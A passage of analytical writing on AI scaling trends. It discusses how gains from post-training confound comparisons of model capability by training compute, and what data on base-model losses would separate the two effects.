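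If post-training improves as compute grows, analyzing more models won't necessarily separate the two effects, because newer models tend to have both lower-loss base models and better post-training. If post-training improves quickly just as the gains from pretraining begin to shrink, scores could keep rising in a straight line, and an analyst who left out post-training would wrongly conclude that a fixed compute ratio gives a constant lead. Controlling for release date, as Ivanov does, corrects for this only if post-training improves at the same rate for every developer and model size.

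The closed models span the most useful range, but OpenAI plotted their losses against dates rather than training compute. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against FLOP, which would show whether OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026 because of larger runs or better methods. To learn how the capability gap changes, researchers would also need base models that differ widely in compute but receive the same post-training. With the follower at 10^26 FLOP and the leader at 10^27, the results of the two formulas in the table differ by almost six points, a difference that several such pairs of models could reveal.
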